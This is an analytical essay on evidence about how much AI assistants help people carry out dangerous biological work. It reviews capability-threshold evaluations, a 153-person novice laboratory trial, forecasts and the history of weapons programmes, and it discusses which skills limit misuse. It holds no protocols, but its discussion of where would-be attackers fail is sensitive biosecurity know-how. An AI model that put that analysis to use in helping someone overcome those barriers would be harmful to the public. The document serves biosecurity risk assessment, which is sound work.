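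Outside Anthropic, most of the evidence concerns models working alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that its earlier GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on questions about correcting laboratory protocols, while experts scored 54%. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that models had overtaken scientists with doctorates at troubleshooting, and that models with tools such as search could increasingly produce feasible protocols. "Feasible" is a lower standard than avoiding 18 separate fatal errors, and the tasks differed, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's finding that nobody wrote a complete protocol.

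### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic uses these trials to decide whether a model has crossed either of two chemical and biological (CB) thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns new weapons. Under the wording Anthropic has used since June 2026, a model crosses it if it can substitute for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

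The distinction between known and new weapons is largely a judgement about how much an assistant would have to work out. Somebody has already worked out how to make a known weapon, and parts of the method may be public, so an assistant has to find those parts, explain them and fill the gaps. No complete procedure exists for a new weapon, so the assistant would have to help create one.

Anthropic finds it hard to say whether its models have crossed CB-1, but treats recent ones as if they had. It concluded that Mythos 5 fell just short of CB-2, and called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Mythos 5.1, only modestly more capable, also fell short. This might suggest that assistants can now supply procedures for what is already known but can't derive new ones. If so, an answerer could still usefully withhold the procedures for its discoveries.

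That inference is only partly right, because Anthropic gives two main kinds of reason for its conclusion about CB-2. The first is that the models produce few new ideas. They recombine published work well, but reviewers rarely saw an approach they considered original, and Mythos 5.1 tended to arrive at the same design however people prompted it. This weakness would give no protection once an answerer had released a principle, because the principle would supply the new idea.

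The other reason is that the models have poor judgement about how to make an idea work. They propose over-complicated designs, play down real obstacles to users until somebody objects, and overlook how errors build up over many steps. Mythos 5.1 also wrote plans that ignored stated limits on space and staff. These are failures in working out the procedure, so they would remain even if the idea came from somewhere else.

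One of Anthropic's tests roughly separates choosing an approach from working out the procedures. Anthropic fellows with scientific or technical backgrounds tried to design a new or enhanced biological agent with Mythos 5.1. The model helped substantially with choosing and refining an approach, but graders considered the plans only marginally feasible because of large gaps in the protocols and logistics. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues had the opposite problem, doing the engineering well but failing at the research. The difference is probably due to feedback, since a written biology protocol looks as good with an error as without one.

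So releasing only principles still seems to restrict people somewhat in biology, at least those who can't spot the errors themselves. It restricts experts less. Specialists who tested the recent models were mostly able to reach attack scenarios they rated largely feasible, and they caught mistakes that less experienced users carried forward. One reviewer of Mythos Preview cautioned that the model may seem to help people most where they know least partly because they don't recognise errors outside their own field.

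### Weaknesses in the trials

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, observes that the CB-2 decision rests mostly on people's impressions of the model's judgement, ideas and technical guidance. The models look much stronger on the automated tests. For example, Mythos 5.1 matched leading human specialists at predicting and designing the behaviour of short biological sequences. Anthropic replies, in effect, that such tests are short and carefully specified, and that performance drops when a user doesn't know how to steer the model. That is plausible, but a decision about very large risks still depends on the opinions of a few dozen people.

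The companies also test their own models, and it is hard to know which way this biases the results. A company has a commercial reason to find its product safe enough to release, but it may also benefit from describing the product as formidable. Removing the safeguards for a test can also skew the results. Anthropic thinks the unrestricted version of Mythos 5.1 used for these tests had somewhat worse judgement than the final model, in which case the tests would understate the final model's abilities.

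Graders may also give credit to a plan that would fail because it resembles the published literature, or mark down an unfamiliar one that would have worked. Anthropic says it could not check in a laboratory whether the biological designs from its tests would function, and it warned in the Opus 4.5 system card that success at writing a protocol may correlate poorly with success at carrying one out.

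None of these trials compared people who had the finished procedure with people who had only the principle. The lack of a group with the finished procedure matters less in a desk trial, because its members could get full marks by copying. It matters more that nobody started with only a principle. The virus in Anthropic's protocol trial is described in published work, and all the participants could search the literature, including reports by people who had already done the work. Even so, biologists with doctorates and a very capable assistant each made several fatal errors. They would presumably have made more with only a principle to go on, unless the principle led to something much simpler to build.

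A desk trial based on a recent discovery with an unpublished method would directly test whether people using AI assistants can work out a procedure from the published principles. Graders could compare the answers with a method known to work, which they couldn't do in the plant disease exercise. The trial still wouldn't show how many people could carry out the procedures they had written. For that reason, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices in a laboratory.

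## Trials with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest public trial of whether AI assistants help untrained people do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues at Active Site, a research nonprofit, gave 153 people eight weeks to attempt five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Together, the tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the materials were low-risk and each task was independent of the others, so nobody could produce anything dangerous.

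Participants had to work out how to do each task and then do it, so the trial measures derivation and execution together, or d × e in the terms used above.

### Eight weeks without a protocol

About four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates, and half studied biology or a related field, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Random assignment gave 77 of them access to AI assistants and the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone. The assistants were the then current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters turned off. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks, so most of the work relied on models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.

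Every participant got a short statement of what to achieve but no instructions. Staff gave no technical help and didn't explain the equipment. Participants chose their own materials from an inventory that deliberately included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. They worked in 39 sessions of four hours. They could read online forums but not post on them, and they had to promise not to study the tasks at home. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

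This trial is more relevant to principle-only release than the virology task in the desk trial by Zhang and colleagues, because it withheld the protocol, whereas everyone in the virology task had the published paper. But the techniques are standard, and instructions for them are easy to find online. Participants mostly had to find a published procedure, choose between versions of it and adapt it to what the laboratory had. Someone starting from an answerer's new principle would find much less published guidance. The results also don't give a withholding ratio directly, because no group received a finished protocol.

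### Four people against five

The main measure, which Hong and colleagues had announced in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI assistants did so, as did five of the 76 people without them.

| Task | With assistants | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
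| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The percentages for the separate tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial for general readers. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The difference for growing cells comes close, and it becomes significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%). However, dropping the others partly undoes the random assignment, and with several tasks, one might look significant by chance.

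Participants with assistants also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and with fewer attempts. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the assisted group completed each step except the final step of assembling DNA. So assistants seem to have helped people start tasks and get further into them without much affecting how many finished.

The headline result is less informative than it sounds, because so few people in either group succeeded that one or two lucky participants could have changed which group did better. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without assistants and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

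They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned to do before seeing the data. The model estimates that assistants multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). It gives a probability of about 86% that assistants help at all.

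The same statistical model estimates a 1.32-fold benefit for the three core tasks together, even though the assisted group did slightly worse in the raw count. The two can differ because the model treats the effect on one task as evidence about the effect on another. This is reasonable for tasks that use similar skills but doubtful here, since assistants could easily be good at explaining how to grow cells and bad at choosing DNA. The range is a better summary than the 1.42, and it makes a very large benefit from these AI models unlikely.

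Success was also concentrated in a few people. If success at DNA assembly were unrelated to success at virus production, about two people in each group would be expected to manage both, and so complete the core tasks. The actual numbers were four and five. These counts are tiny, but they suggest that some novices were much better at this work than others. Consistent with that, people in the internet group who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at growing cells.

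### What people had expected

Before anyone knew the outcome, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report that the median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the assisted group. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, said 8% and 16%. Virologists were the least accurate of the three groups, at 30% and 40%, and biosecurity experts came in between. There were only 17 virologists, so their inaccuracy may be partly chance, but it suggests that people who do this work every day underestimate how hard it is for a beginner.

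Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writes in a post for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that this surprise is one of the main reasons the result is informative. It settled a long disagreement about how well novices do without AI. He is right about the level of success, because a true rate of 27% would almost never produce four successes in 77. The trial is much less informative about the size of the uplift. The median forecasts imply that assistants would multiply success by about 2.25, which falls within the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters could therefore have been roughly right about the multiple while being badly wrong about both success rates.

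The result changed opinions only a little. The forecasters had also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of assisted novices to complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial with newer models in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those are cautious forecasts, and Parry and colleagues note that AI has been outpacing most forecasters' near-term expectations on benchmarks.

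### Ten people at Los Alamos

An earlier pilot study had the opposite problem, a task that was too easy. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Over three days, the participants had to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, using materials the researchers had laid out.

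Three of the five novices with the assistant finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group, who worked without it. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. The paper gives the totals after a second attempt as four and three, but it describes only two successes in the internet group, one on each attempt.

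Experts also stepped in when anybody got stuck. They tried not to give away the next step, but their help probably raised the success rate in both groups, which makes the groups harder to compare. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task couldn't separate the groups well, because most people without the assistant could more or less do it. Ideally, they write, almost nobody could complete the task unaided. But finding such a task would take a lot of piloting, so they recommend choosing one that fits the threat being studied and making it harder, for example with a time limit or mislabelled samples. Active Site's core tasks were nearly that hard, and almost nobody with an assistant completed them either.

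The study's observations are more useful than its counts. While preparing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could process images and speech, because they expected beginners to prefer spoken and visual guidance. Volunteers found it distracting and returned to text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, but o1's long answers slowed people down.

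*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, uses an instruction to press a nonexistent red button as an example of why demonstrations of AI laboratory assistants that can see and hear may be misleading. It also argues that plausible descriptions do well on written tests, but even small errors in them cause problems at the bench. A grader may not mind a small mistake about the equipment, but it can delay a beginner for hours. The beginner will discover that the button is missing, but a wrong choice of materials may go unnoticed for days, and participants in the larger trial made many mistakes of that kind.

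### Counting the people who had a workable plan

Twelve of the 77 assisted participants in the Active Site trial succeeded at assembling DNA. Before any bench work, each participant had to choose the right components from a collection and a suitable method for joining them. They could make those choices at a desk from the information supplied, so an assistant should be able to help a lot.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis that undermines the view that participants chose the right materials but had difficulty with the hands-on work. That had seemed to be the case because the trial recorded 56 of the 60 assisted participants who requested any materials as having requested the right ones, yet only 12 went on to succeed. The reanalysis found that many people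 had requested several sets of components, only some of which were right. The team read the participants' notebooks to see which components each of them had used in their last attempt.

| Assisted participants | Number |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right components | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

So 31 of the 60 ended with a plan that could not have worked, however skilfully they carried it out. Twelve of the 60 succeeded, or 20%. All 12 were among the 29 with a workable plan, so the success rate in that group was 41%. If everybody had started with the right components and method, and had then done as well as those 29, about 25 would have succeeded, so a correct plan might have about doubled the success rate.

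In the earlier model, d was 29/60, or 48%, and e was 41%. The withholding ratio, 1/d, was about 2.1. This is the closest thing to a measurement of that ratio for novices in a laboratory, but several things could make it wrong.

The calculation assumes that the people who chose wrongly were as skilled at lab work as those who chose correctly. They may well have been less skilled, because somebody who checks an assistant's suggestion carefully is probably also careful with a pipette. The clustering of successes also suggests that people who were good at one task tended to be good at others. The next table shows how much the result depends on this assumption.

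| How well the 31 would have done with a correct plan | Expected successes out of 60 | Withholding ratio |
|---|---|---|
| As well as the other 29 | 25 | 2.1 |
| Half as well | 18 | 1.5 |
| No successes at all | 12 | 1.0 |

The last row is too pessimistic because it assumes that none of the 31 could do the bench work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say only that the hands-on success rate "could be as high as" 41%. That figure is based on 29 people, and by the usual statistical conventions the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 59%.

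Other errors could lead us to underestimate how much a full protocol would help. Notebooks show what people used last, and someone who found a workable plan only in week seven had little time left to practise it. A person who received the plan on the first day would have had many more attempts. A full protocol would also specify more than the components and method, such as the order of the steps and how long to wait between them, so some of the 17 people who failed with a workable plan may have failed because it lacked such details. Of the 77 participants, 17 never requested any materials. Some had presumably dropped out, but others might have begun if they had known what to ask for.

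A reasonable guess is that withholding the plan reduced success at this task by between a third and a half. That is a modest restriction compared with the invented ratio of 20 used earlier for people working alone, and the estimate is for assistants that are now well over a year old.

A trial could measure the ratio properly by giving one group a correct plan and the other only the objective, with the same assistant for both. It would need a little over 70 people in each group to tell 41% from 20% reliably, almost exactly as many as Active Site recruited per group. Groups of that size would be enough because this is a single task with a decent success rate. A trial of the whole sequence of core tasks, where about one person in twenty succeeded, would need groups several times larger.

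### What better advice would change

Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2025 models made several serious mistakes in advising participants, which 2026 models no longer make, and that the older models handled badly written questions much worse. They expect a new trial with current models to find more uplift, but they base this prediction on the quality of the advice, and nobody has yet observed novices following it.

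Suppose a newer assistant led 90% of novices (an invented figure) to the right components and method, compared with 48% for the older ones. Even if the assistant didn't improve anyone's bench work, so that e stayed at 41%, the success rate at DNA assembly among people who requested materials would rise from 20% to 37%, and the withholding ratio would fall from 2.1 to 1.1. Giving a novice the correct plan would then add very little to what the assistant had already provided.

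The effect on the whole sequence would be smaller in absolute terms. If a perfect plan for DNA assembly doubled the number of people who completed all three core tasks, still only about 10% of the assisted group would complete them, up from 5%. That is close to the 11% the forecasters expect in 2030, and it would come from correcting advice on a single step.

### Whether hands-on skill was the barrier

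Before the reanalysis, the trial seemed to show that the physical difficulty of laboratory work limited how much chatbots could help. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares it with the desk trial by Zhang and colleagues, in which assistants greatly improved novices' answers, and concludes that the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. The participants' opinions support this. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single assistant, presumably because a video can show how to hold and move things. Over the eight weeks, people with assistants became less convinced that the assistants were helping, while people without them became more convinced that they would have helped.

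The results of the individual tasks fit this reading badly. Growing cells depends heavily on skills people usually learn from a mentor, such as keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Hong and colleagues call this success rate much higher than anticipated, although they had assumed 53% when planning the trial's size, which is almost exactly what happened.

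The planning figures for DNA assembly were much less accurate. The researchers had assumed that 59% would succeed without assistants and 86% with them, the largest benefit for any core task, but the actual rates were 18% and 16%. Assistants therefore seem to have helped most with the task that appeared to depend most on hands-on skill, and not at all with DNA assembly, which had the most to work out on paper. Of the 48 people who requested materials for DNA assembly and failed, 31 had an unworkable plan.

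Hands-on skill was still an obstacle. The other 17 had the right components and a suitable method but failed, compared with 12 who succeeded. Virus production was also hard, even though participants received most of the components ready-made. Only people who had already succeeded at growing cells could attempt it, and about a quarter of those in the assisted group completed it. Some of the rest may have run out of time, because they could start only once their cells were healthy.

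Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on would-be attackers' inexperience, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since 69% of assisted novices learned one such skill in eight weeks without a teacher. This support is weaker than it seems, because many more people can do one of the tasks than can do all of them in sequence. Participants also didn't have to join the tasks together. They began each one with supplied materials, so a mistake in DNA assembly could not spoil the virus they produced later.

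### Weak models and vague questions

If much of the failure was in the planning, either the models gave bad advice or the participants failed to get good advice from them. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, blames the models. He said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". This is consistent with the trial's records, which show that assisted participants submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

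Participants also seem to have used the assistants poorly. Everyone had four hours of training in how to write questions and check answers, but it didn't cover laboratory work. Some participants hardly used the assistants at all, and 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might be the quickest way to find out what went wrong. Righetti says trials like this one may underestimate what models can do in the real world, because novices may be slow to learn how to use them and outside developers may need months to build good tools around a new model. He adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials underestimate or overestimate what models can do.

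Heavier users did not do clearly better, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence that more use would not have meant more success. This evidence is fairly weak, because people who are struggling also ask more questions, which would hide a benefit. The estimate is also imprecise, and is compatible with heavy use either somewhat lowering the odds of success at growing cells or more than doubling them.

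More pictures might not help much either, since some volunteers at Los Alamos preferred to read text. But the two explanations are compatible. A model that answers well only when the question is well put is a weak model for a novice, even if it may be useful to a virologist. If newer models cope better with vague questions, as Rodriguez and colleagues found, the same participants would do better with them without changing their habits.

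Choosing components has a fixed answer, but much laboratory work doesn't, such as deciding what to try after an experiment fails. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five recent AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision and asked for the next step. The two best, running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which the team based on what the laboratory had actually decided. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

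A one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist might supply such a hint without noticing, but a novice probably couldn't. These projects were research in genomics and drug discovery, which is harder than troubleshooting a standard technique. Also, a laboratory's actual decision isn't always the best one available. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that current models would let novices succeed at everything the models can plan.

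Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. New tests of planning keep appearing, but one of the latest, *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which covers the design of DNA-assembly work, states that it doesn't measure whether models improve results at the bench. Laboratory trials take longer. According to METR's post, the Active Site trial cost 1.9 million dollars and took a team of four more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. Righetti argues that the cost is comparable to that of a good set of test questions, that the shortage is of people who can run such trials rather than of money, and that somebody should run one about every six months. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial.

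### Whether novices were the right people to test

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the result but says the trial studied the wrong people. It argues that experts benefit from a better model long before novices do, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. By the time a trial shows that beginners can complete the whole sequence, people with partial training may have been doing so for years. The essay adds that some of the best-known attackers were trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the American anthrax attacks of 2001.

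A commenter replied that if one person in a million would kill on a huge scale given the chance, there would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans but only 0.2 among the 200,000 with doctorates in biology. Experts would then need a success rate 1,500 times that of novices to pose an equal danger. The weak point is the assumption that intent is equally common in both groups, though if Amodei is right that ability and malice rarely go together, the imbalance is even greater. The essay's author replied, reasonably, that the number of experts with such intentions is low but not zero, and that each of their attempts would do more expected damage.

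It is hard to say who is right about the total risk. Novices matter more for judging principle-only release, because they are the people it mainly restricts. It would be useful to know more about people with intermediate training, such as a biology degree and a year of laboratory work. They might be able to carry out a good plan fairly reliably but not write one. If so, an assistant that improved the plan would raise their chance of success more than anyone else's.

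No trial seems to have tested such people, or experts, in a laboratory. Experts are hard to compare because a recent graduate and a professor with 20 years in virology differ far more than two beginners do. The essay suggests having each expert do two similar tasks, one with an AI assistant and one without, and comparing that person's two results. This would work with fewer participants, provided the tasks are equally hard and doing the first helps little with the second.

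The essay also objects to the conditions of the trial. A determined attacker would be more motivated than participants paid by the hour (though they also got a bonus for finishing), and could email professors with a cover story or ask questions on a forum. These objections are fair, but that kind of help would have been available to both groups, so it might raise the success rate without raising the uplift. It could even reduce the uplift if people on a forum can correct the same mistakes an assistant can.

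*From Protocol to Pipette* describes a novice who designs an experiment with an AI assistant and has trained staff or an automated "cloud laboratory" carry it out. The novice's poor bench skills would then hardly matter, and success would depend mostly on whether the plan was right and whether anybody at the laboratory asked what it was for.

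## Hands-on skill, equipment and materials

A novice who could send a plan to a cloud laboratory would no longer need hands-on skill, but a person or machine at the laboratory still would. Many people who study weapons programmes think a lack of this skill has always been a bigger obstacle than a lack of instructions. If they are right, someone with the complete procedure may still be far from having a weapon. That is reassuring about the total danger, but it isn't obviously a reason to withhold the procedure, and some of the history suggests that withholding it would achieve little.

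### Programmes that had the documents

The physicists who began the American atomic bomb project thought the hard part would be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh, who recount this in The Independent, write that many of them did engineering that the physicists had underestimated.

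MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that a crucial part of weapons design exists in people and not in equations or diagrams. If the current designers stopped work and trained no successors, they write, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense be "uninvented", because anyone who started again would have to reinvent part of the work.

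Several countries have in effect tested this claim. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal in 2013, reviews the main cases. The Soviet Union had documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but it still had to build an entire nuclear industry and rediscover American working practices, which took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain had Fuchs himself and had sent a group to Los Alamos during the war, but it also had trouble copying the American device and ended up with a slightly different one.

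In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, whose designers could read everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests failed, and one explosion was too weak to bring down the tower that held the device. This is a slightly unfair test of written knowledge, because the new laboratory was deliberately trying unfamiliar designs and materials. In 1964 Livermore ran the Nth Country Experiment, in which three postdocs designed a bomb on paper. The laboratory's own early failures are still a reason for caution about that design.

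These cases suggest that withholding documents may do little to restrict people, although they are usually cited as reassurance. According to news reports that Dennis cites cautiously, China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two. Dennis thinks the gift hardly affected how soon Pakistan had a bomb of its own, because its engineers still had to learn how to build one. If he is right, withholding the blueprints would have achieved very little, and the withholding ratio for Pakistan was close to 1. This is weak evidence, though, because nobody knows how long Pakistan or the Soviet Union would have taken without the documents. Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but won't necessarily stop.

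One could also object that the blueprints weren't procedures in the sense used here, because competent people evidently couldn't carry them out without a lot of further work. A complete procedure would be much longer than anything Fuchs passed on, and there doesn't seem to be one in the historical record. So we can't infer from the failures of countries with stolen plans how well they would have done with instructions from an AI assistant.

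The best-known version of the argument for biology is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, about programmes that struggled even though they had the documents. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she objects to the common inference that biological weapons must be easy to make because the equipment has many legitimate uses and anybody can buy it. She thinks this wrongly applies a nuclear way of thinking, in which access to material and technology is what matters. Her view comes partly from an oral history of the American and Soviet programmes.

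Protocols are hard to follow partly because each records what worked in one laboratory. Another laboratory will have different water, equipment, supplies and staff, and somebody has to adapt the protocol to them. If large government programmes found this hard, a few individuals would presumably find it harder. But those programmes wanted weapons on a military scale, which a lone attacker may not, and none of them had an AI assistant.

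### Three kinds of know-how

"Tacit knowledge" covers several different things, and an assistant can help with some much more than others. Jia and colleagues, the SecureBio scientists who doubt that inexperience is much protection, divide it into types that other researchers had proposed earlier.

*Weak* tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down, or has written down somewhere hard to find. A heat pump installer may know that units in a certain kind of corner always ice up, but never have had a reason to put it in a manual. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as the installer's ability to braze a joint, which a reader can't get from a page about brazing. *Communal* tacit knowledge belongs to a group. The electrician, the fitter and the manufacturer's technician each know part of the job, and the firm has habits for coordinating their work.

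Laboratory work involves similar tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, mentions the small decisions and troubleshooting steps that never appear in a paper's methods section. Most of these are presumably weak tacit knowledge. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, emphasises the bodily kind, the muscle memory and sense memory that people acquire from hands-on teaching and cannot get from reading.

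In the 1930s, the Berkeley group that invented the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, published many papers about it. Physicists elsewhere often found they couldn't build one without help from a former Berkeley student. Merle Tuve, one of the best experimenters of the time, hired such a student to make sure his cyclotron would work. Someone like that brings both knowledge that could be written down and hands-on skill, and it's hard to tell afterwards which mattered.

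Weapons design also depended on a group. Dennis reports that the American laboratories needed roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that only about 50 people had that level of judgement even at the height of the Cold War. These designers relied on machinists and assemblers who had skills of their own.

An assistant can state weak tacit knowledge if anyone has recorded it. It can describe a bodily skill, and perhaps criticise a photograph of the result, but the user still has to practise. It might replace some communal knowledge by answering questions that would otherwise go to an electrician or a fitter, as long as the missing colleagues would have contributed advice and not labour.

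None of this knowledge is permanently tacit. When the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built most of that skill into a machine that users now need only some training to operate. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has also partly eroded tacit knowledge. So e, the chance of carrying out a procedure, tends to rise over time even if nobody releases anything new.

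### Weeks for some skills, years for others

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real obstacle for novices. But they object to counting it and basic laboratory skill as one barrier, because the combination looks harder to overcome than the parts a person may need. They estimate how long each skill takes to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids and keeping work sterile | Days with supervision, weeks without |
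| Running a whole protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a protocol to new equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

As evidence, they note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students, some still at school, enter an international genetic engineering competition each year. Teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Training material is widely available, and many protocols still work despite a fair amount of error.

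The authors base their argument on roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on a trial. Experienced people are probably good judges of what a skill involves but may have forgotten how long it took them to learn. The virologists who forecast the Active Site trial were far too optimistic about beginners. The figures for degrees and competitions show that many people learn these skills, but most of them have teachers, so the figures don't show how quickly someone would learn alone. The Active Site trial is better evidence on that point, but it supports only the first row of the table.

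Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Jia's group both think the deeper kind of know-how is hard to acquire. They disagree about whether an attacker needs it, and nobody can safely settle this by experiment. Governments trying to build large arsenals did need it, but Jia and colleagues believe that the simplest route to misuse does not require it.

The bottom row of the table matters most for principle-only release. Someone working from an answerer's new principle would run into undocumented failures, because nobody would have done the work before. Diagnosing such failures is the slowest skill to learn and a large part of derivation. So when a principle is unfamiliar, the shortage of expert judgement lowers d as well as e, even if basic skills are common.

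### A language model that learns from watching experts

Even know-how that can be written down is hard to collect, because experts often can't explain what they do. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could get round this in maths tutoring by studying experts' behaviour. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, read 320 conversations in which a young pupil had made a mistake, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. It then wrote a guide to how the experts seemed to decide what to say.

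The researchers compared this with a three-step guide that an earlier team had based on interviews with four expert tutors. They recruited people with no experience of tutoring maths, randomly assigned them to different guides or to none, and had each person respond to five pupils' mistakes. All the groups saw the same three examples of expert replies. The final sample was 456 people. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for how caring it was, and the table shows how far the novices fell short of experts on the average of these two scores.

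| Guidance for the novices | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Guide from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without the conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the conversations, any length | −0.09 |

The last guide did significantly better than the one from interviews, and novices who used it scored about as well as experts. The improvement was mostly in warmth, and the two guides did not differ significantly in usefulness. GPT-4o had identified that experts acknowledge the pupil's effort and finish with encouragement, and it made each of these a separate step, whereas the interview guide listed encouragement as one option among several. So the model found something that experts do but don't emphasise when asked, although it isn't the part that corrects the arithmetic.

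People still supplied most of what the experiment needed. Expert tutors had already answered all the pupils' mistakes, and the novices wrote their own replies. Nobody had to learn a physical skill. The method might work for laboratory know-how if someone had recorded enough experts at the bench, but there would be no experts to record for an answerer's new discovery. The guide GPT-4o wrote without the conversations gives a rough idea of what remains in that case, and it was no better than what the experts could put into words themselves.

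### Laboratories with a model in charge of the experiments

A model can also learn by running experiments. According to OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 improved a standard method of cloning DNA so that the same amount of starting DNA gave 79 times as many correct copies. OpenAI did the work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, using harmless materials.

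In each of five rounds, the model proposed eight to ten variations of the first step, and scientists carried them out and uploaded the results. They gave it no advice beyond answering clarifying questions. It also suggested 13 variations of the second step in a single batch. Many of the early gains shrank when the scientists repeated the experiments, but those from the best variations of both steps held up.

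The new version of the first step, which OpenAI considers the more original, was only 2.6 times as efficient as the old one. The best change to the second step was a very simple change in how to handle the cells, and it gave a 36-fold improvement. Laboratories generally avoid such handling because they regard the cells as fragile, but the cells tolerated it. In this case the unwritten know-how was partly wrong, and a model without a biologist's habits had an advantage. OpenAI says the gains are specific to its set-up.

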